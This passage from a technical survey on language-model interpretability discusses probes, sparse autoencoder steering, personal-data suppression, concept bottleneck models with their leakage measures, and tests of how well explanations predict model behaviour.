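The probe's success may also be weaker evidence of Qwen's medical knowledge than it seems. One physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patient care. A classifier that only distinguished cases written for the study from real messages would have an AUROC of 0.83. The probe reached 0.964 in the first of Qwen's 28 layers, which suggests that much of the information it needs is in surface features of the text.

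The probe predicts the physicians' label, not Qwen's mistakes. It could still catch a mistake when its prediction differs from Qwen's answer, and Basu and colleagues suggest using it as a separate monitor that sends cases to a person. The separator vector is closer to an error predictor because it distinguishes detected from missed hazards, with an AUROC of 0.814. But each activation has 3,584 numbers and there were only 144 cases, so a vector calculated this way would separate the cases it was calculated from to some extent even if the labels were random.

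### What the failed methods show

The SAE result is weak evidence about SAEs in general. Basu and colleagues trained their SAE on only the 62,662 tokens in the 400 cases, fewer than four tokens for each of its 16,384 features. About 1,455 features were active on each token, many more than in the densest SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained. Features learned this way may not represent any concept cleanly.

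It is also surprising that SAE steering changed none of the 144 outcomes, when adding a random direction at strength 1 changed 14. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. The edit may instead have been too small, since it set features to values typical of very similar cases, or it may not have been applied as intended. Comparing the activations and the exact wording of the replies before and after the edit would help distinguish these explanations.

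Basu and colleagues describe Steerling's 33,732 concepts as medical, but *Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025), Guide Labs' own account of how it built the concepts, describes a general library. The library covers web text, code, mathematics, science, philosophy and law as well as medicine, and its examples include Mesopotamian mythology and the orbits of moons. Basu and colleagues therefore tested whether a general set of concepts can correct medical judgments.

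Steerling is also a base model, as Nguyen (2026) explains in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, so it has had no training in following instructions. Before steering, it flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases, so it could barely do the task, and any edit had very little skill to preserve or improve. In the physician-written cases, where the steering was scored, it flagged 36% of the hazards. An edit that made it answer again at random, with the same 36% chance of flagging a hazard, would correct 36% of the missed hazards and lose 64% of the detected ones. Suppressing random concepts came close to this, correcting 31% and losing 62%.

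The developer's tests suggest that Steerling's concepts affect its text. Nguyen steered it toward 100 concepts and had a language model judge the results. The average concept score rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while the quality score fell from 1.633 to 1.371. This is evidence that steering can change the topic of the text, which is much easier than correcting a medical judgment.

Studies of other errors agree with the Qwen results. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that medical errors can be read from activations, but that adding a fixed direction to the activations doesn't correct the errors. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) studied models' tendency to make up facts about things that don't exist. Real and invented names were perfectly separable from layer 5 onward, but steering along the direction that separated them made the fabrication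 worse. The paper traces this to a mechanism that copies the name in the prompt into the answer, which outweighs the signal that the name is unfamiliar. Steering along another direction, for refusing to answer, did change the behavior, although that direction was a poor detector of invented names.

### Suppressing personal data

A feature might be easier to use for preventing a particular output than for producing the right one, for example to stop a model from repeating personal data it has memorized. Researchers usually count such an intervention as a success if it makes the true name or phone number less likely. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether this drop in likelihood shows that researchers have found the right feature.

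They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B on invented medical records containing names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. Testing three layers per model and four types of data gave 36 cases. In each, they chose the SAE feature whose suppression most reduced the probability of the true data on a small set of records, then tested it on other records. The edit subtracted twice the feature's contribution, which reversed its sign.

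By the usual standard, the intervention worked in 17 of the 36 cases, where the average log-probability of the true data fell by at least 0.3. Lee and colleagues then added a second measure, which sums the ranks of the true tokens on a logarithmic scale:

$$b = \sum_{t} \log_2(\text{rank}_t)$$

If one token drops from first to second place in the model's ranking, $b$ rises by 1. To pass the stricter test, an edit had to raise $b$ by at least 1, and its effect on both measures had to be at least five times that of a random direction of the same size at the same tokens. Only one case passed, and three passed when the required ratio was lowered from five to two.

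The results at Gemma's layer 20 show why the control matters. Suppressing the chosen feature made names less likely, but the random directions made them even less likely for all 50 test records, as did each of 20 directions taken from other features of the same SAE. This edit and a similar one in Qwen reduced leaks by damaging the models, lowering accuracy on medical and general knowledge tests by 12 to 34 percentage points.

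In the one success, for names in Llama's layer 16, the random directions had almost no effect, none of 20 other features had nearly as large an effect, and accuracy on the knowledge tests changed by no more than one point. The intervention also worked with all nine prompt formats, including one in Korean. So a single SAE feature can sometimes suppress an output selectively, but the usual measure doesn't distinguish this case from the other 16.

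Lee and colleagues had chosen the features by the measure they were questioning, so they repeated the search with features chosen for being active just before the personal data. They report that 146 of 150 were indistinguishable from random directions. This second result is less convincing because they compared how much of the memorization effect remained after each edit and counted any ratio between 0.5 and 2 as indistinguishable. A feature that removed 40% of the effect, when the random direction removed none, would have a ratio of 0.6 and still count as no better than random.

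### A correction that worked

The best evidence for correcting a model through its features comes from an experiment in which people used feature labels to decide which features to remove. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by learning gender instead of profession, and no one could tell from that data which it had learned.

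Their method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Use gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature affects the classifier's accuracy, and keep the ones with large effects. This left 67 features.
2. Have a person inspect each feature, looking at the texts that activate it and the words that become more or less likely when it is removed.
3. Ablate the features that the person considers irrelevant to the task. Here, these were 55 of the 67, including ones that promote words associated with women.
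4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still removed.

Marks and colleagues tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column shows the classifier's accuracy on whichever of the four groups it got wrong most often.

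| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablating the 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The corrected classifier was almost as good as one trained on balanced data, although Marks and colleagues used no balanced data to correct it. They also tried choosing 55 of the 67 features by their measured effect on gender accuracy, which does require balanced data. This gave the same accuracy on professions but lower accuracy for the worst group (62.9%). Human judgment therefore selected features at least as well as that measurement did. The same approach failed with individual neurons because people could tell what almost none of them represented.

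This problem was easier than correcting a missed hazard, partly because the error had one main cause that was present in the activations, so removing it was enough. A model that overlooks a hazard may need a signal that is missing or too weak, and ablation can't supply one. Marks and colleagues also started with features that had a large estimated effect on the classifier, and then interpreted them. Basu and colleagues chose SAE features that were more active on hazardous cases, without checking whether those features affected the answer.

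The experiment covers one bias in a two-way classifier built on a tiny model. It also lacks a control that removes 55 of the 67 features at random, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the human choices and how much from keeping only a few features. SAEBench's test of spurious correlation removal uses the same idea, but Chanin's results cast doubt on its scores, so it isn't clear how reliably the method works with other SAEs.

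### Actionability as the standard

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that researchers should judge interpretability work by whether it helps someone make a decision or a change they wouldn't otherwise have made. For methods that change a model's output, they propose asking whether the method beats ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, whether it works on other models and inputs, and whether it leaves unrelated abilities intact. They consider it too lenient to compare interpretability methods only with each other.

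By this standard, the gender experiment does well because it solves a problem that ordinary fine-tuning on the available data would not. The medical study lacks an important comparison, because Basu and colleagues added a reminder about signs of urgency to Steerling's prompt but not to Qwen's. If one extra sentence in the prompt corrected more than 19 of Qwen's 79 missed hazards, there would be little reason to use the separator vector.

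One objection is that nobody can predict which discoveries will become useful, so demanding immediate applications could discourage basic research. Orgad and colleagues attribute this view to the researcher David Bau and largely accept it. They want usefulness to be one measure of progress and don't expect every study to have an application. They also argue that practical tests improve the science, because an explanation that leads to a successful change is less likely to be an artifact of the analysis.

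Their definition of an action includes deciding when to trust a model, so a feature could meet the standard without correcting anything. For example, a company could use the feature to send answers that are likely to be wrong to a person or a more capable model. This doesn't require causal evidence, but the feature would have to predict errors better than the model's own confidence, which is usually already available. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) made this comparison for six models that write code. Probes could detect information about correctness in all six, but they did not consistently outperform the models' confidence, and steering toward correct code did not reliably improve results.

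## Do concept bottleneck models make names, predictions and causes agree?

Probes and SAE features describe models that weren't designed around them, which is one reason a feature can have a good label, or predict an error, without affecting the answer. In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts first, and the model has to reach its answer through them. This helps names, predictions and causes agree but doesn't guarantee it, because a named concept can carry information that its name doesn't mention.

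### How the bottleneck works

Koh and colleagues introduced the current design in 2020. It divides a network into two parts. The concept encoder $g$ turns an input $x$ into one value per concept, usually between 0 and 1, and the head $f$ predicts the answer from those values alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

In CUB, a standard test, the input is a photo of a bird, the concepts are 112 visible traits such as wing color, and the answer is one of 200 species. The head is often linear, so you can calculate how much each trait contributed to the answer.

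Training requires examples with both the right answer and the right concepts. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, set out the three methods that Koh and colleagues proposed:

- **Independent training:** The encoder learns to predict the concepts, and the head separately learns to predict the answer from the true concepts.
- **Sequential training:** The encoder learns first. The head then learns from the encoder's predictions, including its mistakes.
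- **Joint training:** Both parts learn at once by minimizing $\lambda\mathcal{L}_c + \mathcal{L}_y$, where $\mathcal{L}_c$ measures errors on the concepts and $\mathcal{L}_y$ measures errors on the answer. A small $\lambda$ puts little pressure on the concepts to match their names.

A person can also correct the model while it is in use. If the encoder labels a red wing as brown, a birdwatcher can correct those values, and the head predicts the species again.

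In principle, this design meets all three criteria, assuming each concept value carries only the information its name describes. The names are accurate because training penalizes concept values that differ from people's labels. The concepts predict the answer because the head receives no other input. They also cause it, because the photo can affect the predicted species only through them, so no backup elsewhere in the network can undo an edit.

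### How leakage breaks the agreement

Because a concept's value can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a jointly trained encoder can use small differences, such as that between 0.6 and 0.9, to pass the head extra information that lowers the error on the answer. Researchers call this leakage. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode it in the value for tumor grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade would also erase that information.

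Suppose the hospital rebuilds its chatbot with a single concept, "chest pain" (the numbers here are invented). The head outputs advice to call an ambulance when the concept's value is above 0.75. A nurse checks 1,000 messages and sets the value for each to 1 if the patient has chest pain and 0 if not.

| Message | Number | Value | Chatbot's advice | Advice after the nurse's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
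| Chest pain, emergency | 200 | 0.9 | Ambulance (right) | Ambulance (right) |
| Chest pain, no emergency | 300 | 0.6 | No ambulance (right) | Ambulance (wrong) |
| No chest pain, emergency | 100 | 0.1 | No ambulance (wrong) | No ambulance (wrong) |
| No chest pain, no emergency | 400 | 0.1 | No ambulance (right) | No ambulance (right) |

Every value is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. The advice is right for 900 messages, or 90%. Someone who knew only whether each patient had chest pain could be right at most 70% of the time, by never advising an ambulance. The other 20 points come from the difference between 0.6 and 0.9, which separates heartburn from heart attacks. The nurse's corrections erase that difference, and accuracy falls to 60%. For a patient with heartburn, the nurse only confirms the chest pain that the chatbot had already identified, but the advice changes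 from right to wrong.

Independent training would have prevented this leakage. But with a head trained on the true concept, the chatbot would never advise calling an ambulance, so it would still be useless.

Two studies from 2021 found this problem in real models. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that when concept values are not limited to 0 or 1, the head can use information they contain about the answer or about other concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues found that joint and sequential training tend to store extra information about the input in the concepts. They also found that after all three kinds of training, the encoder often relied on parts of the image unrelated to the concept.

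*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports results that suggest how much accuracy leakage can add. On the bird photos, jointly and independently trained models both had a concept accuracy of 95.6%, but the joint model's species accuracy was 70.8% and the independent model's was 63.9%. When each concept value had to be 0 or 1, the gap nearly disappeared, with 65.0% for the joint model and 64.4% for the independent one. Leakage probably explains most of the original gap. Some of the gap may be legitimate, because a value of 0.6 can also reflect uncertainty about a wing's color, and rounding removes that too.

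### Measuring leakage

The simplest measure compares the model with the best possible predictor that sees only the true concepts. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the surplus:

$$\Lambda = \max(A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{best}},\, 0)$$

For the chatbot, this is $0.90 - 0.70 = 0.20$. The measure doesn't apply to models that explicitly give the head a second source of information, since these can legitimately beat any predictor limited to the concepts.

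Parisini and colleagues measure what happens after someone corrects every concept. Their intervention score compares the model's own head with a head trained on the true concepts, when both receive the true concepts:

$$S_{\text{int}} = A_{\text{true-concept head}} - A_{\text{corrected model}}$$

The chatbot's score is $0.70 - 0.60 = 0.10$, or 10 points. The nurse would notice a larger loss of 30 points, which is the sum of the two measures. The corrections erase a surplus of 20 points, and another 10 points are lost because the head handles the true values badly.

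Each measure can miss leakage that the other detects. If the true concepts fully determine the answer, the best predictor is always right and there can be no surplus. For example, Parisini and colleagues could train a head to identify every species from the full set of bird traits. The intervention score can also be zero despite leakage. If 300 of the chatbot's 500 chest-pain messages had been emergencies, instead of 200, the corrected chatbot would have matched the best predictor at 70%. Parisini and colleagues therefore treat a poor result after correction as proof of leakage, but they don't rule out leakage when the result is good.

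They also propose a more direct measure, which doesn't require any corrections. It asks how much more a concept's predicted value $\hat{c}_i$ reveals about the answer $y$ than the true concept $c_i$ does:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer, and $I$ is how much knowing the value reduces it. Knowing whether a patient has chest pain removes 4% of the uncertainty about the ambulance, while knowing the chatbot's value for chest pain removes 59%, so the score is 0.55. This measure shows which concept leaks. Its correlation with the intervention score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 on eight datasets. A companion measure detects information that concepts carry about each other.

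### Accurate concepts, unresponsive models

Two models that Parisini and colleagues trained on computer-generated images of simple shapes provide the clearest evidence that accurate concepts are not enough. The models differed only in the weight $\lambda$ on the concepts, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Both got essentially every concept and answer right, but their intervention scores were 0.000 and 0.674. Correcting all of the second model's concepts lowered its accuracy from 100% to about 33%, although almost none of them were wrong. As with the nurse's heartburn patients, the corrections changed only how far each value was from 0 or 1.

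A low $\lambda$ was one of several causes of leakage. Removing some of the concepts needed for the task increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear head for a nonlinear task increased it in 7 of 9, even though people often choose a linear head to make the model easier to interpret.

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2025, revised 2026) compared three models on the bird photos. One was a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a pair of vectors, one for present and one for absent, instead of a single number. It had the highest concept accuracy, 91.5% compared with 90.8% and 90.6% for the others, but correcting its concepts improved its answers the least. The accuracy figures therefore wouldn't have helped to choose the model that responded most to corrections. But the differences in accuracy are tiny and each model was trained only once,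 so the result doesn't show that better concepts make a model less responsive.

Concept accuracy can also stay high while accuracy on the final task collapses. When Huang and colleagues trained a standard concept bottleneck model with only 10% of the concept labels, its concept accuracy fell from 90.8% to 85.5%, but its species accuracy fell from 65.3% to 10.4%. The use of average accuracy may partly explain this, because a model that never detects a rare trait will still be right about most birds. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) uses AUROC for this reason.

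Debole and colleagues studied models that learn their concepts from another AI system's labels instead of an expert's. To detect leakage, they tried to predict the answer from the concepts that should be least relevant to it. If the model's values for those concepts predict the answer better than the true values do, the concepts must contain extra information. Across three datasets, they found no strong correlation between the concepts' accuracy and their scores on tests of leakage and other aspects of quality.

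### Is some leakage harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that removing leakage is often the wrong goal, although most researchers in this field treat leakage as a defect. People can rarely list and label every concept a real task requires. A model that uses only an incomplete list will be inaccurate, like the chatbot that never advises calling an ambulance, and few people will choose an inaccurate model just because it is easier to interpret.

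The alternative is to keep the extra information where corrections won't erase it. The hospital could give its chatbot a second, unnamed number for anything else in the message that suggests an emergency. The nurse could then correct "chest pain" without touching that number. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C), \qquad I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

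The first, sufficiency, requires the unnamed part $R$ to contain everything in the input that helps predict the answer and is missing from the true concepts $C$. The second, localization, requires the part of the model that a correction changes, $\bar{C}_i$, to contain what concept $i$ contributes to the answer. Localization is hard to train for directly, so Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty for wrong answers after all the concepts are set to their true values. The expectation is that localization will follow, because localizing is the simplest way for the network to reduce that penalty.

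The main test used only 22 bird traits, too few to identify most species. A model trained with the penalty and using 500 additional unnamed numbers identified 73.3% of the species, while an independently trained model without leakage identified 47.6%. The two recognized the traits almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.937 and 0.939. The leaky model also did better throughout the series of corrections, but corrections barely helped it when it was trained without the penalty.

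Espinosa Zarlenga also compared each head's five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same in both models, nearly as many as in two models trained with different random seeds (4.45). This suggests that the leaky model uses the named traits in much the same way. But weights don't fully show what a model relies on, as the truth probe in Gemma showed, and 22 traits cannot account for the 26 extra points of accuracy.

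Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the named concepts explain only part of such a model's answers, but replies that an incomplete list of concepts limits every model's explanations. However, it limits them in different ways. The model without leakage doesn't use some relevant facts about the bird, but anyone who has its 22 values and its head can work out exactly which species it will predict. To do the same for the leaky model, they would also need 500 numbers that nobody can interpret.

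A good response to corrections can also be misleading. Developers often train concept embedding models with random corrections, which select the vector for "present" or "absent" according to the true concept. Parisini and colleagues found that on two of five datasets, including the bird photos, the vectors that a correction would select contained more information about the answer than the others. Correcting a concept can therefore improve the answer partly by selecting a more informative vector, whatever the concept means. The model with 500 unnamed numbers avoids this problem because a corrected trait is 0 or 1.

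*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, shows that the two conditions don't guarantee that corrections help. It proves that corrections can do any amount of harm even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as you like. The head may have learned to combine the unnamed part with the encoder's usual mistakes, so fixing a mistake but leaving the unnamed part alone gives the head a combination it doesn't handle well. The proof measures harm by squared error, which has no upper limit, and in its example a correction changes only the cases where the concept was wrong. It doesn't show that corrections usually do much damage.

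The penalty prepares a model for having every concept corrected, but a busy nurse might check only two or three out of fifty. To test partial correction, Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird traits and corrected the traits one at a time in 512 random orders. With the penalty, correcting all 50 traits slightly reduced the average error. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections.

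They then added a second penalty, which applies during training whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, while species accuracy stayed at about 78%. An order counts as harmful however small the increase, and most increases were small. The largest increase in each order averaged 0.0054 with the first penalty and 0.0004 with both, while correcting all 50 traits in a model with neither penalty raised the error by 0.0198. These are averages over many photos, so they don't show how often a correction would make the answer wrong for a particular bird. Harm was greater when the chosen traits left more of the answer unexplained, which is when accurate prediction most requires leakage.

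### Adding named concepts to a sparse autoencoder

Localization resembles what SAE researchers hope for, a feature that contains only one concept. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) tested how often ordinary features have both an accurate label and a matching effect in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. They scored all 65,536 features of an SAE trained on CLIP, a model that turns images into vectors. The interpretability score measures how closely a feature's activity across many images matches the best of 1,197 concept names. For the steerability score, they set the feature to a high value while LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, processed a blank white picture. They asked LLaVA to say in one word what the picture showed, then compared its answer with the feature's label.

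| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low interpretability** | 36.26% | 25.03% |
| **High interpretability** | 19.87% | 18.84% |

Fewer than a fifth of the features scored high on both interpretability and steerability. That figure depends on the cutoffs, because "high" only means above this SAE's average. A more informative result is that 49% of the features with high interpretability also had high steerability, compared with 41% of those with low interpretability. For a second SAE, trained on a different image model, the figures were 46% and 42%.

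This compares single features within one SAE, which was not possible with Wang and colleagues' averages. A better label makes a feature only slightly more likely to steer. Even this small advantage may be inflated, because the steerability test, like AxBench's, uses the label as its target.

The SAE also lacked many concepts that a user might want. It had at least one matching feature for 96% of the names in the original list, but for only 28% of 20,000 common English words. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore kept the roughly 30,000 features with the best combined scores, deleted the rest, and trained new features for missing concepts. The training rewards the new features both for matching their names and for changing the reconstructed activation in a way that the encoder maps back to the same concept.

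| Features | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| All original SAE features | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Original features that they kept | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| New features with chosen names | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Kept and new features together | 0.244 | 0.261 |

The combined SAE steers better than the original, but only because Kulkarni and colleagues deleted some of the original features. The kept features steer slightly better on their own than together with the new ones, and their high average is unsurprising because they were chosen partly for their steerability. The new features match their names best, and users can choose their concepts. They steer less well than the kept features but better than the average original feature.

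### Language models with built-in concepts

Steerling-8B, the model that Basu and colleagues tested on medical hazards, applies the bottleneck to a full language model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how its developer, Guide Labs, built it. A concept layer sits between the last transformer layer and the weights that produce the logits. It divides each activation $h$ into a sum of named concepts $\hat{k}$, a sum of concepts without names $\hat{u}$, and a remainder $\varepsilon$. If $w_y$ is the list of output weights for a token $y$, the token's logit is the sum of three contributions:

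$$\text{logit}(y) = w_y \cdot \hat{k} \;+\; w_y \cdot \hat{u} \;+\; w_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

This makes the immediate effect of an edit predictable. If a concept named "medical emergency" adds 1.2 to the logit for "ambulance", setting it to zero lowers that logit by exactly 1.2. No later layer can offset the change, as one may when researchers edit an SAE feature in the middle of a model.

The exact sum doesn't show that the named concepts matter much, however. The remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave out, so the equation would still hold exactly if the concepts were random. The named concepts' importance depends on how much of each logit they supply. Madsen and colleagues discourage the model from relying on the remainder by randomly dropping parts of it during training, and they report that models trained with more compute rely on it less. But a prediction is no easier to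 understand if it relies on unnamed concepts instead of the remainder.

Leakage is still possible. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept named "sports" that also carries information about gender. If someone edited this concept, the model would correctly calculate the effect, but the name would describe only part of what they had edited. In a test of the names, people rated from 1 to 5 how well different names fit a set of words characteristic of a concept. Guide Labs' names averaged 3.98, names that other people had written 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72. This is good evidence that the names make sense to people, but the test can't show whether the model's value for "sports" also contains information about gender.

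Even with this architecture, an edit can put the model in a state that training did not cover. Madsen and colleagues therefore count an explanation as faithful only if training covers the kind of edit used to test it, for example by keeping edits within a concept's normal range of values. Similarly, corrections to the bird models became reliable only after training had penalized the errors that followed corrections. Nguyen's tests showed that Steerling responds to steering, but steering its hazard concepts did not help it recognize medical emergencies.

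## Can a description be judged by how well it predicts the model's behavior?

Raters judged whether each of Steerling's concept names fit a list of words. A harder test is whether a description helps someone predict what the model will do. Researchers call this simulatability and can use it to test anything from a feature's label to a page of the model's own reasoning.

Raw accuracy isn't enough, because people can often guess a model's output without any explanation. The controlled measure subtracts an observer's accuracy without the explanation from the accuracy with it:

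$$\Delta = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}$$

Suppose a nurse reads 100 new messages to the invented hospital chatbot and predicts whether it will advise calling an ambulance. She gets 84 right from the messages alone, and 86 when she also sees the labels of the active features. The labels added only two percentage points, so her 86% accuracy is weaker evidence for them than it sounds.

### Explanations that models write about themselves

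Hong and Roth (2026) ran this test with human participants in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require some unstated reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GPT-4 answered 50 questions and explained its answers. For each question, participants predicted GPT-4's answers to seven altered versions. One kind of alteration swaps a key term for a related one, so that a question about a cheetah outrunning a car becomes one about a sports car. Hong and Roth described GPT-4 as a "robot" and told participants to predict its answer rather than give their own.

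The explanations made people's predictions more accurate. They also helped two language-model judges, which Hong and Roth tested on a wider set of explanations. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points on average for the weaker judge and about 15 for the stronger one, which had less room to improve because it already predicted better without explanations. When the altered question included extra background facts, for example, the stronger judge was right 62.7% of the time without an explanation, compared with 40.5% for the weaker judge.

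A score of 40.5% on yes-or-no questions is worse than chance, probably because the judges could decline to guess when they thought they had too little information. If so, part of the weaker judge's gain may come from answering more often rather than predicting better.

An explanation can also improve predictions without describing how the model reached its answer, because it contains useful facts about the question. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) measured how much this matters. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the original answer. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

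| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| A justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| The most influential token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of its benefit was not specific to the model being predicted. When GPT-5-mini used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, the average gain was still 18.2 points, about three-quarters of the gain for Llama itself. In one example, the question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. Any competent model would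 probably decline to answer, and the reasoning gave GPT-5-mini the information to predict that.

The ranking of explanations also depends on the task. On StrategyQA, justifications written after the answer helped the judges slightly more than step-by-step reasoning did.

### When the observer solves the task alone

Language models are convenient observers because studies with people are slow and expensive. But a language model can often do the task itself, so its predictions may have little to do with the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found signs of this in a test where a language model, the simulator, predicts the outputs of text classifiers. The classifiers' tasks include sorting biographies by occupation and deciding whether a film review is positive.

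Poché and colleagues balanced the test so that the classifier was right on half of the texts and wrong on the other half. A simulator that always gave the correct class would therefore match the classifier 50% of the time. Yet simulators that knew only the task and the names of the classes scored above 70% on several datasets. To get 70%, a simulator has to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes:

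$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$$

It can do this without any information about the classifier if the same texts mislead both. A biography of a surgeon that mostly discusses teeth might mislead either of them.

Adding explanations changed the predictions very little. Three of the four simulators improved slightly, but Llama 3.1 8B did not follow this pattern. The quality of the explanation often made no difference. For a classifier that separated dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that class. The simulator's average score was 0.712 with either method.

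Hong and Roth's human participants had clear instructions to predict the robot's answer, but similar instructions don't seem to solve the problem for language models. When Poché and colleagues explicitly told the simulator to imitate the classifier, its scores generally fell.

An earlier fix hid the class names, so the simulator had to predict "Class_0" instead of "surgeon". Without examples or explanations, the simulator can then do no better than chance. But an explanation can score well just by revealing which name belongs to which number. Poché and colleagues showed this with a deliberately useless method whose only concepts are the class names, so that it explains a prediction of Class_0 with the concept "surgeon". It outscored every real concept method they tested.

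The clearest gains came on hard distinctions, such as anger versus annoyance, where the simulator couldn't rely as much on its own judgment, so these results don't prove that simulators ignore explanations. Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the classifier's errors and always including a baseline that leaks the class names.

### Labels that describe a feature's effect

Feature labels need a different version of the test, because a feature is only one of many influences on the output. Paulo and colleagues propose one option, intervention scoring, which compares the label with what the model writes when someone turns the feature up.

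Paulo and colleagues found that intervention scores correlated negatively with several activation-based label scores, according to *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025). This fits Arad and colleagues' evidence that features closely following the input tend to have little direct effect on the output.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels in both directions. Their input test is the mild one that He and colleagues also used, with five sentences that fit the label and five that don't. The output test works as follows:

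1. Turn the feature up while the model continues three openings, such as "I think", at four increasing strengths. This produces 12 short texts.
2. Do the same with two random features, setting the strengths so that all three features change the model's next-token probabilities by similar amounts.
3. Show a language-model judge the label and the three sets of texts, and ask which set the label describes. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

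They compared three ways of writing a label. The usual method, which they call MaxAct, gives a language model the passages that activate the feature most. VocabProj gives it the tokens that the feature most promotes and most suppresses, according to the logit lens. TokenChange turns the feature up on 32 random passages and lists the tokens whose logits change most on average. Unlike VocabProj, it reflects how later layers process the feature.

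Each kind of label did better on the test that matched its evidence. MaxAct labels scored higher on the input test, and VocabProj and TokenChange labels scored higher on the output test. The largest gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points, but for residual-stream features in Gemma 2, the gap on the output test was only about 6 or 7 points. Choosing among candidate labels by their simulation score didn't change this pattern. For neurons in a Llama model, labels chosen that way scored highest on the input test but still scored lower than VocabProj and TokenChange labels on the output test.

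Combining the methods usually gave the best labels. For example, one feature is active mainly in sentences about business and competition, and it promotes words about war. Both facts are needed to explain the feature, which seems to represent phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared MaxAct and VocabProj labels for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described complementary aspects of the feature, and for another 23, the VocabProj label was a broader version of the MaxAct label. The labels for the other 13 had no clear connection.

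The output test is fairly easy, since even a vague label can be enough to distinguish a feature's texts from those of two random features. Even so, the best labels led to the right texts only about two-thirds of the time for features in the residual stream, and less than half the time for features in the feed-forward layers. Some features may have effects too weak or too varied for any short label to capture.

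Labels based on output can also help researchers study features that never activate in a sample of ordinary text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features and tried to activate each with about 1,600 prompts built from the VocabProj and TokenChange lists. They succeeded with 62% of the residual-stream features but only 9% of the feed-forward ones. In most successful cases, the prompt was a single token after the marker that opens a text. Such a result shows that the feature can activate, but not that it does anything in normal use.

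### Concepts trained to be predictive

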